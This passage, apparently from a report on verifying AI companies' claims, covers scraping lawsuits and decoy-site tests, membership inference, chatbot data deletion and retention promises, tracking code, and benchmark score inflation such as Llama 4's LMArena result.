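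When Reddit sued in June 2025, Anthropic told reporters that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously" (Claims Journal, 2025). Since then the two sides have mostly argued about which court should hear the case and which law applies. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, and in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) warns readers that her order uses phrases such as "the Court finds" but rests on Reddit's allegations and decides only where the case will be heard. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in state court that federal copyright law bars the suit, and the judge did not indicate how he would rule, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026).

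The spokesperson's statement therefore belongs under "alleged and unresolved", and it may stay there even if Reddit wins. One of Reddit's five claims is that Anthropic committed fraud by saying it had stopped scraping, but a court could find that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement without deciding whether the July 2024 statement was true.

### Decoy websites and the Perplexity test

Logs from a busy site are hard to interpret because a company could have obtained the same text elsewhere. A decoy site removes that problem. The tester puts unique text on a new website that nobody has linked to, forbids crawlers to read it, and then looks for the text in a company's product.

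Corral and colleagues used this method in 2025 on Perplexity, a company whose AI product answers questions from web pages. They checked Perplexity's public declaration of its crawlers' names and IP addresses. One of these crawlers identifies itself to websites as "Perplexity-User/1.0". A site owner would naturally conclude that blocking the declared names keeps Perplexity out.

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity ignored robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. To test this, Cloudflare's engineers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. They gave each a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers and added firewall rules to block the crawlers Perplexity had declared. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their content in detail. According to the engineers, when a site blocked the declared crawler, a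 second one visited using the browser identification of Chrome on a Mac and changing IP addresses. They estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one.

The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's crawler fetched robots.txt and stopped. When the engineers removed the ban from the file but kept a block page in place, the crawler stopped again, and no disguised visitor followed. On this evidence, OpenAI's declaration about its crawlers was accurate. The comparison also makes the Perplexity result more convincing, since a flaw in the decoy sites should have affected the results for both companies.

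The test has limits. Cloudflare caught a product fetching pages to answer a question, which is different from a developer adding pages to a training set. Cloudflare also sells the blocking tools that its post recommends, and it used its own software to identify the disguised traffic on other sites. Perplexity rejected the findings, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the bot was not the company's. Nobody can now repeat the original test, because a crawler's operator can change its behaviour overnight, and the engineers predicted that this would happen. If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity's list of crawlers was misleading by omission. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, but no court or regulator has ruled on the test. This case is therefore also "alleged and unresolved", although the evidence is better than in most cases with that label.

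A separate lawsuit describes a way of collecting data that would be hard to detect with logs or decoys. Reddit (2025) accuses Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells web-scraping services, of getting around the security measures that protect Reddit's data. It alleges that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results, so the requests would have gone to Google's servers instead of Reddit's. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August that the suit could go ahead, and the parties were still litigating it in November.

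### Testing the model itself

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular text. It does not require the company's files or a server log. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it was trained on, so it should predict them slightly better than similar texts outside its training data.

Suppose a health magazine that never licensed anything to Tarn suspects that Tarn trained on its articles from 2022. A tester feeds an article into Tarn's model and notes, for each word, the probability p that the model gave to that word before seeing it. The article's score is the average surprise over its n words:

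L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A model that predicted every word correctly and with complete certainty would score 0. But a low score alone doesn't show that the model was trained on an article, because any competent model would score low on a formulaic article about washing hands. The tester also needs a second set of articles that the model cannot have seen, to find out what scores unseen articles normally get.

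The tester uses that set to find the cut-off below which only 5% of the unseen articles fall. If the 2022 articles were not in Tarn's training data, about 5% of them, or 10 out of 200, should also fall below it. If 60 do, luck is not a believable explanation.

The argument works only if the two sets are alike in everything except whether the model could have been trained on them. Articles published after Tarn finished training can't have been in its training data, but they mention new drugs and guidelines, which make them harder to predict. Suppose unseen articles from 2022 score 3.0 on average and articles from 2026 score 3.3, both spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cut-off based on the 2026 articles is then about 2.8, and 26% of the 2022 articles fall below it even if Tarn was trained on none of them. The tester would report 52 of 200 articles as suspicious, all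 of them false positives caused by the difference in the articles' ages.

A tester can check for this mistake by training a simple program to sort the articles into the two sets without using Tarn's model. If the program succeeds, the sets differ in some way that has nothing to do with training, and the comparison is invalid.

The cleanest comparison set has to be prepared before publication. The magazine could write two versions of each paragraph, toss a coin to choose which to publish, and keep the other private. A model that never saw the magazine would assign the published version a higher probability about half the time. If the model being tested did so for 560 paragraphs out of 1,000, chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 10,000 attempts. The FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI kept from OpenAI serve a similar purpose. Most authors, however, published their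 work years before they had any reason to keep a second version.

Even a sound test can miss a text that was in the training data, because the text may have appeared only once among the trillions of words used to train a large model. The tester also needs the model's word probabilities, which a company can decline to provide. A long, distinctive passage reproduced by the model is more persuasive evidence than a small difference in scores, but failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. According to the US Copyright Office, Meta gave its Llama models extra training to keep them from memorising and reproducing text.

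A positive result also doesn't show where the copy came from. The model's scores would be the same whether Anthropic had bought a novel or taken it from LibGen, and Alsup's ruling depended on that difference. Only the company's own records could show how it got the book.

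## Checking statements about storing, deleting and sharing user data

A user who deletes a conversation with a chatbot can check little more than that it has gone from the screen. The company may hold several more copies, each with its own deletion deadline, on machines the user cannot inspect.

### The life of a deleted chat

If a nurse pastes a patient's medical history into a consumer chatbot and then deletes the chat, it disappears from the nurse's chat history immediately, but the company still has a stored copy. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules that copy for permanent deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same limit for Claude. A promise to delete chats "within 30 days" normally refers to this stored copy.

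Different deletion rules apply to other copies. If ChatGPT saved the patient's history as a separate file, deleting the chat leaves the file in place. Anthropic keeps chats for years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage rules. Some companies also pay people to read a selection of chats and grade the answers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns users of its Gemini chatbot that deleting their activity does not delete chats that reviewers have read. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account, but that does not remove a patient's name from the text the nurse typed.

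A legal hold, which is a duty to keep data that may be evidence in a lawsuit, overrides the ordinary deletion deadline. If a chat has already been used for training, the company can remove it from the data for its next model, but it cannot delete the chat from the finished model the way it deletes a file.

| Copy | What happens after the user presses delete | Does "deleted within 30 days" cover it? |
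|---|---|---|
| Chat in the user's history | Disappears at once | Yes |
| Stored copy | ChatGPT and Claude: gone within 30 days, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| Separately saved file | ChatGPT: stays until the user deletes the file too | No |
| Backup | ChatGPT, saved files on business accounts: up to 30 days more | No |
| Chat flagged for safety | Claude: up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the scores the safety systems gave it | No |
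| Human reviewer's copy | Gemini: up to 3 years | No |
| Copy under legal hold | Stays until the hold ends | No |
| Training copy, with identifying details removed | Claude: up to 5 years if the user allowed training, though Anthropic will not train future models on a deleted chat | Not clearly |
| Model already trained, or in training | The chat's influence remains | No |

These exceptions do not make the 30-day promise false, because the companies publish them. OpenAI's privacy policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, gives the deadline and its main exceptions in the same sentence. The promise becomes misleading when a salesperson or a news story repeats the deadline without the exceptions. The invented company Tarn promised to delete *every* letter after 30 days. If it keeps flagged letters for two years, that promise is false, even if keeping them is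 reasonable.

A user can partly test a company's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days by waiting until that period ends and then requesting a copy of all the personal data the company holds. OpenAI accepts these requests through an online portal. If the copy includes the deleted chat and no exception applies, the promise was false. If the chat is missing, the user still has only the company's word that it was erased.

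### Amazon's Alexa recordings

The best-documented accusation of a broken deletion promise concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and conduct that began years before ChatGPT's release. When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon saves an audio file and a written transcript. Amazon told users they could "view, hear, and delete" their voice recordings at any time and delete the location data its app collected.

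In 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC, when users asked Amazon to delete recordings, it deleted the files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere that it could use to develop products. It handled location data similarly. Amazon discovered the location problem in early 2018, took some corrective action in September 2019 and did not fully fix it until early 2022. The complaint also accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent objected, and of keeping transcripts even after a parent objected. Children speak differently from adults, so these recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

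A parent who pressed delete would have had no reason to suspect this. The details about dates and databases came from a government investigation.

Amazon agreed to a $25 million civil penalty in a settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes a court order that requires Amazon to delete data when users ask and to remove child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them. The order also forbids Amazon to misrepresent how it stores or deletes voice and location data, or to build or improve any product with data that customers have told it to delete.

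Because Amazon settled, no court found that it had broken its promise. The two agencies also describe its conduct differently. An FTC official accused Amazon of "flouting parents' deletion requests", while the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had failed to delete everything "on some occasions". Strictly, the violation is therefore "alleged and unresolved", but allegations this specific, followed by a penalty this large, deserve more weight than an ordinary complaint.

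On the government's facts, Amazon's promise to delete recordings was misleading because it omitted that transcripts were kept. A parent who deleted a child's recording would have concluded that Amazon no longer had the child's words. Amazon's defenders might argue that a transcript is not a recording, but that would make the promise literally true at best.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

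A court order stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete data within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Three days later, Wang restated that wording and refused to reconsider the order (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws entitled them to have erased, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

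Whether it affected a particular user depended on the product. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out who was covered:

| Covered by the order | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| The API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models | API customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers |

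OpenAI published that explanation on 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* quotes users who were angry to discover that their deleted chats still existed. OpenAI's detailed rules made an exception for data it had to keep for legal reasons, so a careful reader had some warning. But near the top of the 5 June post, OpenAI still listed "permanent removal of deleted ChatGPT chats" within 30 days among the controls it gave users. For most consumers that claim was untrue on the day OpenAI published it, as the rest of the post made clear.

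OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its challenge on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the deleted chats could have been evidence for the publishers.

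On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the general duty as of 26 September, as Maatman and colleagues report. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from certain listed accounts. In an update that month, OpenAI confirmed that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted then could still have been within the 30-day period before permanent deletion when the order arrived.

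According to OpenAI, the 30-day statement was true when it was made. It stopped being true when OpenAI was compelled to keep deleted chats, and became accurate again for most new deletions in the autumn. OpenAI may still have a copy of a chat that a user deleted in June 2025 on its servers.

#### The fight over log samples

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs, and this dispute concerned different chats. They first asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges reasoned that chats with no copied text could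 also matter because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence.

The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore contained none of the deleted conversations OpenAI had been keeping since 2025. Some of the chats came from people who had never deleted anything and probably never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

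In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete after Wang's order. They also say OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its data. They wanted the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, which they consider a skewed sample. OpenAI still relied on them in an October brief, citing an expert who had found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the whole sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one copy per 830,000 chats, a rate that is reliable only if the sample is representative.

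The publishers are making these accusations as OpenAI's opponents in a lawsuit, and much of the key testimony is hidden in the public copy of their motion. If OpenAI did continue deleting user data, it disobeyed the court but kept its promise to some users.

### Anthropic's change to training and retention

Anthropic changed its data rules voluntarily in 2025. Until then, it trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, and its default retention period was 30 days. On 28 August, it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Users on its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed, or for 30 days as before if they refused. Business, government and education services stayed under separate terms.

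The change applied only to new and resumed chats, so adding one question to a chat from 2024 could bring that chat under the new terms. Anthropic moved the deadline for existing users to choose a setting from 28 September to 8 October, giving them about six weeks. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic described the change to its policy on training with user chats as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, meaning that Anthropic could now train on chats unless the user disabled the setting. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. The two descriptions are compatible, but Wheeler's includes what happens if users leave the setting on. Wheeler also points out that Anthropic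 may still use chats from people who opted out, if its systems flag them for safety review or the user reports them as feedback.

A statement from early 2025 that Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default and kept them for 30 days matched the published rules, but it was out of date by November. Anthropic announced the change beforehand, so the outcome is "true when made but later changed". Another change shortened a retention period. Under the older rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, the company kept data attached to user feedback for 10 years, compared with five now.

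Data rules can also change for paying business customers. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, but from 9 June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), they had to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Customers who stayed with older models kept their existing terms.

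Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement for eligible customers in September. Anthropic planned to replace it with a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. The correct answer to "does Anthropic keep our prompts?" therefore changed twice in three months for these companies. Anthropic added that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and "never will". Only Anthropic's records could confirm the factual claim about past training, and the rest of the statement is a promise.

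### Tracking code on chatbot websites

Companies also describe who else receives user data. OpenAI tells consumers that it does not share their chat content for marketing or advertising, or their conversations with advertisers. In May 2026 a California resident, Saje Lim, sued OpenAI, alleging that it put tracking code from Meta and Google on the ChatGPT website and that the code automatically sent them users' queries and identifying information without consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026).

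*OpenAI Accused of Handing Over Your Intimate Personal Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a class action filed about a week later describes the data as query *topics*, user IDs and email addresses. Earlier in the year, a Perplexity user had made a similar complaint. He had asked it for legal and financial advice and said Perplexity had disclosed his financial information to Meta and Google. He later dropped the case, which doesn't show whether the accusation was true.

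All of this is alleged, but an outsider can partly test it, unlike a deletion promise. Tracking code is a small program that a website's owner adds to its pages, often to measure advertising. The visitor's browser runs the code and sends a message to the company that supplied it, typically with the page's address and title and an identifier for the visitor. Because the visitor's device sends the message, the visitor can record it.

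A tester would begin with a new account and an email address used nowhere else. They would then open the browser's network panel, which lists every request the browser sends, and type a question nobody else would ask, such as one about purple gallstones in Wolverhampton. Next, they would search the requests to Meta and Google for that phrase, the email address and the account number. Tracking tools often convert an email address into a fixed string of characters, called a hash, before sending it, so the tester can compute the same hash and search for that too.

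The chat's title is worth looking for separately. Chatbots often generate a title from the first question, and if it appears in the page's name or address, tracking code may send it even if the code never reads the conversation itself. The tester can use a second account to ask a different question as a control. If the captured text changes with the question, it came from the chat. The tester should also repeat the test after refusing cookies, since refusing them may turn the tracking code off.

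A positive result shows that particular data left the browser for a particular company on a particular day, but not what Meta or Google did with it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's servers could send data to another company without involving the user's browser. Website owners can also remove tracking code in minutes, so a capture that shows no tracking today is weak evidence about the months before the lawsuits. Captures saved at the time, or archived copies of the page's code, would be better evidence.

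Even clear evidence that the code sent data to Google would leave room to argue about wording. If the code sent only a conversation's title, and OpenAI used the data to count visitors, OpenAI could say that it had not shared a conversation or anything for advertising. But a user whose conversation was titled "Filing for bankruptcy" might reasonably feel misled.

### "Active Listening"

In a 2026 case over a product called "Active Listening", the FTC alleged that CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms had claimed to collect more data than they did. The companies told small businesses that an AI tool could pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements to a chosen area. They also said that these people had opted in.

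On 21 May the FTC announced complaints alleging that both statements were false. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the complaints allege that the firms had no such tool, collected no voice data and obtained no consent, but bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The firms agreed to proposed orders requiring them to pay $930,000 in total, which the FTC intended for CMG's customers, and to stop misrepresenting what voice data they collected and whether people had consented. The proposed orders still had to go through public comment, and the complaints remain allegations.

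Statements about collection and consent need different evidence. To check the statement about collection, a customer could have asked for a sample of the voice data, or at least a record of where it came from. A network capture from an ordinary phone would have shown no recordings being sent to CMG, but that would have been equally consistent with a tool that ran on other people's devices. Checking the statement about consent requires dated records with the exact wording people saw when they agreed. Consent to a long set of terms that mentions "audio features" would not support a claim that people had opted in to having their conversations used for advertising.

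The statements in this case were sales claims rather than clauses in a privacy policy. According to The Decoder, the FTC has warned AI companies that their privacy commitments count wherever they make them.

### A checklist for retention promises

A clinic that wants to rely on Tarn's 30-day promise should ask the company five questions and save the answers with their date. The right-hand column gives answers specific enough to check.

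| Question | What to look for | A usable answer from Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Which product tier? | The exact plan, and whether staff also use personal accounts | "The paid clinic plan. The free trial keeps letters for a year." |
| Which copies? | Backups, saved files, reviewers' copies and training data | "Stored letters within 30 days and backups within 60. We do not train on letters." |
| Which exceptions? | Words such as "security", "legal" and "de-identified", each with a maximum period | "We keep flagged letters for up to two years." |
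| Who can change it? | The company alone, the customer's administrator or a court | "Your administrator can shorten the period. Only we or a court can lengthen it." |
| With what notice? | The number of days, the method, and whether a change reaches data already stored | "60 days by email, for new letters only. We report a court order within three days unless the court forbids it." |

If Tarn will not answer the second question, the clinic should assume that "30 days" means the stored copy and nothing else.

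## Checking statements about performance

Performance is the easiest of the five kinds of statement to check, because a clinic can test Tarn's benchmark score without seeing any of Tarn's records. When a score is disputed, the developer usually did get the score it published, but under conditions that it chose and that its customers may never encounter.

### How an accurate score can mislead

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, examined this choice in its 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions, then compared V4's results on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with its results on others the report left out. V4 did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). On PortBench, a software test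 that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI also chose its own benchmarks, and it works for a government that competes with China. But its findings aren't always unfavorable to Chinese developers. Z.ai described its GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when it was released.

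The number of attempts can matter even more than the choice of test. Suppose Tarn's assistant has a 30% chance of answering each question in a hard medical exam correctly on any one try. With one try per question, it should score about 30%. If Tarn counts a question as solved when any of five tries succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The 30% score is the relevant one for a doctor who asks once and doesn't know the answer.

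More computing power and better software around the model have a similar effect. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, and warned that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". Forlini reports that ARC Prize measured 99.9% when Astra had a particularly powerful set of tools, and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. Even 63% was well above the score of every other publicly released model.

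On tests where the model works as an agent, the software that runs it, called the scaffold, makes a large difference to the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Anthropic found that the test computer's memory limit can also affect results, because a brief spike in memory use could shut down a task that the model would otherwise have completed.

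A model can also score well because the questions were in its training data. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes sharp drops in the scores of DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming exercises that appeared after the models' release or training cut-off. Splitting a benchmark by date is a good check for outsiders because it needs no access to the training data. But the newer questions have to be about as hard as the old ones, and there are often too few of them for a precise score. Developers can search their training data for copies of the test, but a search for matching text misses paraphrased questions.

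The model a company tests may not be the one it sells, as with the version of o3 that OpenAI ran on FrontierMath. The rivals' scores in a benchmark table may also come from different test conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight had rerun the rival models under one set-up. In the Astra post, OpenAI's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems stayed at 97.6%, while the score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead therefore doubled and then partly shrank within about a day.

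### Eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

A fair test of developers' honesty needs a benchmark with few of these complications, and GPQA Diamond comes close. It has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, so it requires no agent software. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested itself and compared the developer's published score with its own result.

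| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
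| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch's score. Dividing the difference by it gives z, the number of standard errors between the two scores. For GPT-5:

z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55

If the two scores differed only by chance, a gap at least this large would occur about 59% of the time. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight is close to either threshold. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overstatement seems to be rare.

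Epoch's comparisons are good evidence against large exaggerations but much weaker evidence against small ones. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a difference in a single comparison must be about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant, so a developer that added two points to every score would pass. Epoch would have needed about 2,600 questions, roughly 13 times as many as it used, to make GPT-5's 1.2-point difference significant.

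The direction of the differences is also slightly suspicious, since six of the eight favour the developer. One of the two exceptions is Mistral's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the seven are higher by 1.1 points on average. Seven fair coin tosses would produce six or more heads about 6% of the time, so luck remains a reasonable explanation.

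Epoch's test may also be more lenient than it looks. Testers usually average 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond, which removes most of the variation between runs, so most of the remaining standard error must come from which 198 questions are on the test. That part of the error should largely cancel out when the two scores are compared, because the developer's score is based on the same questions. However, the test may be stricter in another respect, because it treats the developer's score as exact when it may come from only a few runs. When Epoch tried one open model with different prompts and settings, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeating the same set-up produced a similar spread.

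The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer, all released between 2023 and 2025. It provides little evidence about tests that involve tools, long tasks or votes from the public.

### A broader comparison from 2026

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project at the research fellowship programme SPAR, collected 194 cases in which a developer and an independent tester had both scored the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval about 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

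This is more than four times the average difference in Epoch's table, probably partly because GPQA Diamond leaves little room for choices about set-up. SPAR's data cover 15 benchmarks, and a developer can legitimately pick the best software and the highest effort setting for each.

Independent testers' mistakes may explain another part. Many of them reach an open model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch found hosts that returned empty answers, cut answers off early or ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. A tester who misses such a fault reports too low a score, which makes the developer seem to have exaggerated. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model's score on one benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model.

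The figure of 5.0 also depends on fragile methods. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and the project's own audit lists 27 methodological issues. The same page gives a pair of scores 0.2 points apart as a typical example, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a minority of very large gaps pulls the average up. The method also can't detect whether a developer trained a model on the test questions, because the inflated score would reappear when an outsider ran the test.

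Reuel and colleagues found a similar level of disagreement, though they did not assess which results were right. When more than one organisation had reported a result for the same measure, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A reader who sees an independent score five points below the developer's should therefore ask how the tests were set up before suspecting the developer.

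### Llama 4 Maverick

The published score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's, a difference within the margin of error. Another score from the same launch caused a well-known benchmark scandal.

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If one model's rating is D points above another's, it should win this share of their contests:

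1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as quoted by Willison. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had tuned it for conversation, and it wasn't the model people could download. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, below several older rivals.

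LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model regularly gave longer, more heavily formatted answers in these contests, with many emoticons. Voters evidently liked this style, but a clinic that wants a short referral letter might not.

Meta has a partial defence. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had no explicit rule against customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it experiments with all sorts of versions. LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this one was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", according to Willison (2025).

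LMArena has the better argument. The statement was literally true, and "experimental chat version" indicated that some difference existed. But it misled readers by leaving out what they most needed to know, which was that the freely available Maverick had not earned the score.

Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the team behind the "fudged" scores "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, Meta's table showed buyers the combined strengths of several models, none of which had them all. LeCun was leaving to found a start-up at the time and was openly critical of Meta's AI work. Epoch's result also suggests that the practice did not affect every row, because the Maverick that Epoch tested nearly matched Meta's GPQA Diamond score.

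### Private testing on LMArena

The experimental Maverick was one of many model versions that developers tested on LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million LMArena contests and found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the academic laboratories tested none.

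Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because luck affects every rating and the developer can keep the highest one. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, ten places apart.

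LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Each rating had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, so luck alone would separate two copies by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the experiment was meant to show how far luck can move a model up the ranking, which it did, and nobody had suggested that identical models differed in ability.

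The disagreement over the size of the effect is more serious. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points in its summary, but gives about 50 points for 20 versions in its main text. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena replies that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of ratings arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes.

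A rough calculation gives a figure much closer to LMArena's, at least for versions of equal quality. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will, on average, be rated about two standard errors too high. Given the experiment's margins of error, one standard error is about 11 points, so the advantage would be around 22 points. It shrinks as votes accumulate and disappears once the public model has collected enough new ones. It is therefore largest in the first days after a launch, when most news stories appear.

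When the versions really differ, the gain from choosing the best one doesn't fade. LMArena approves of this because the ranking helps developers find their best model. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address selection, which gives companies a reason to submit dozens of models and hide the scores of all but one. The benefit to the public depends on how well voters' taste matches customers' needs. With Llama 4, customers could not download the version that had won the votes.

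Developers also learn from the contests because they see what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% LMArena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena responds that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by another model, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

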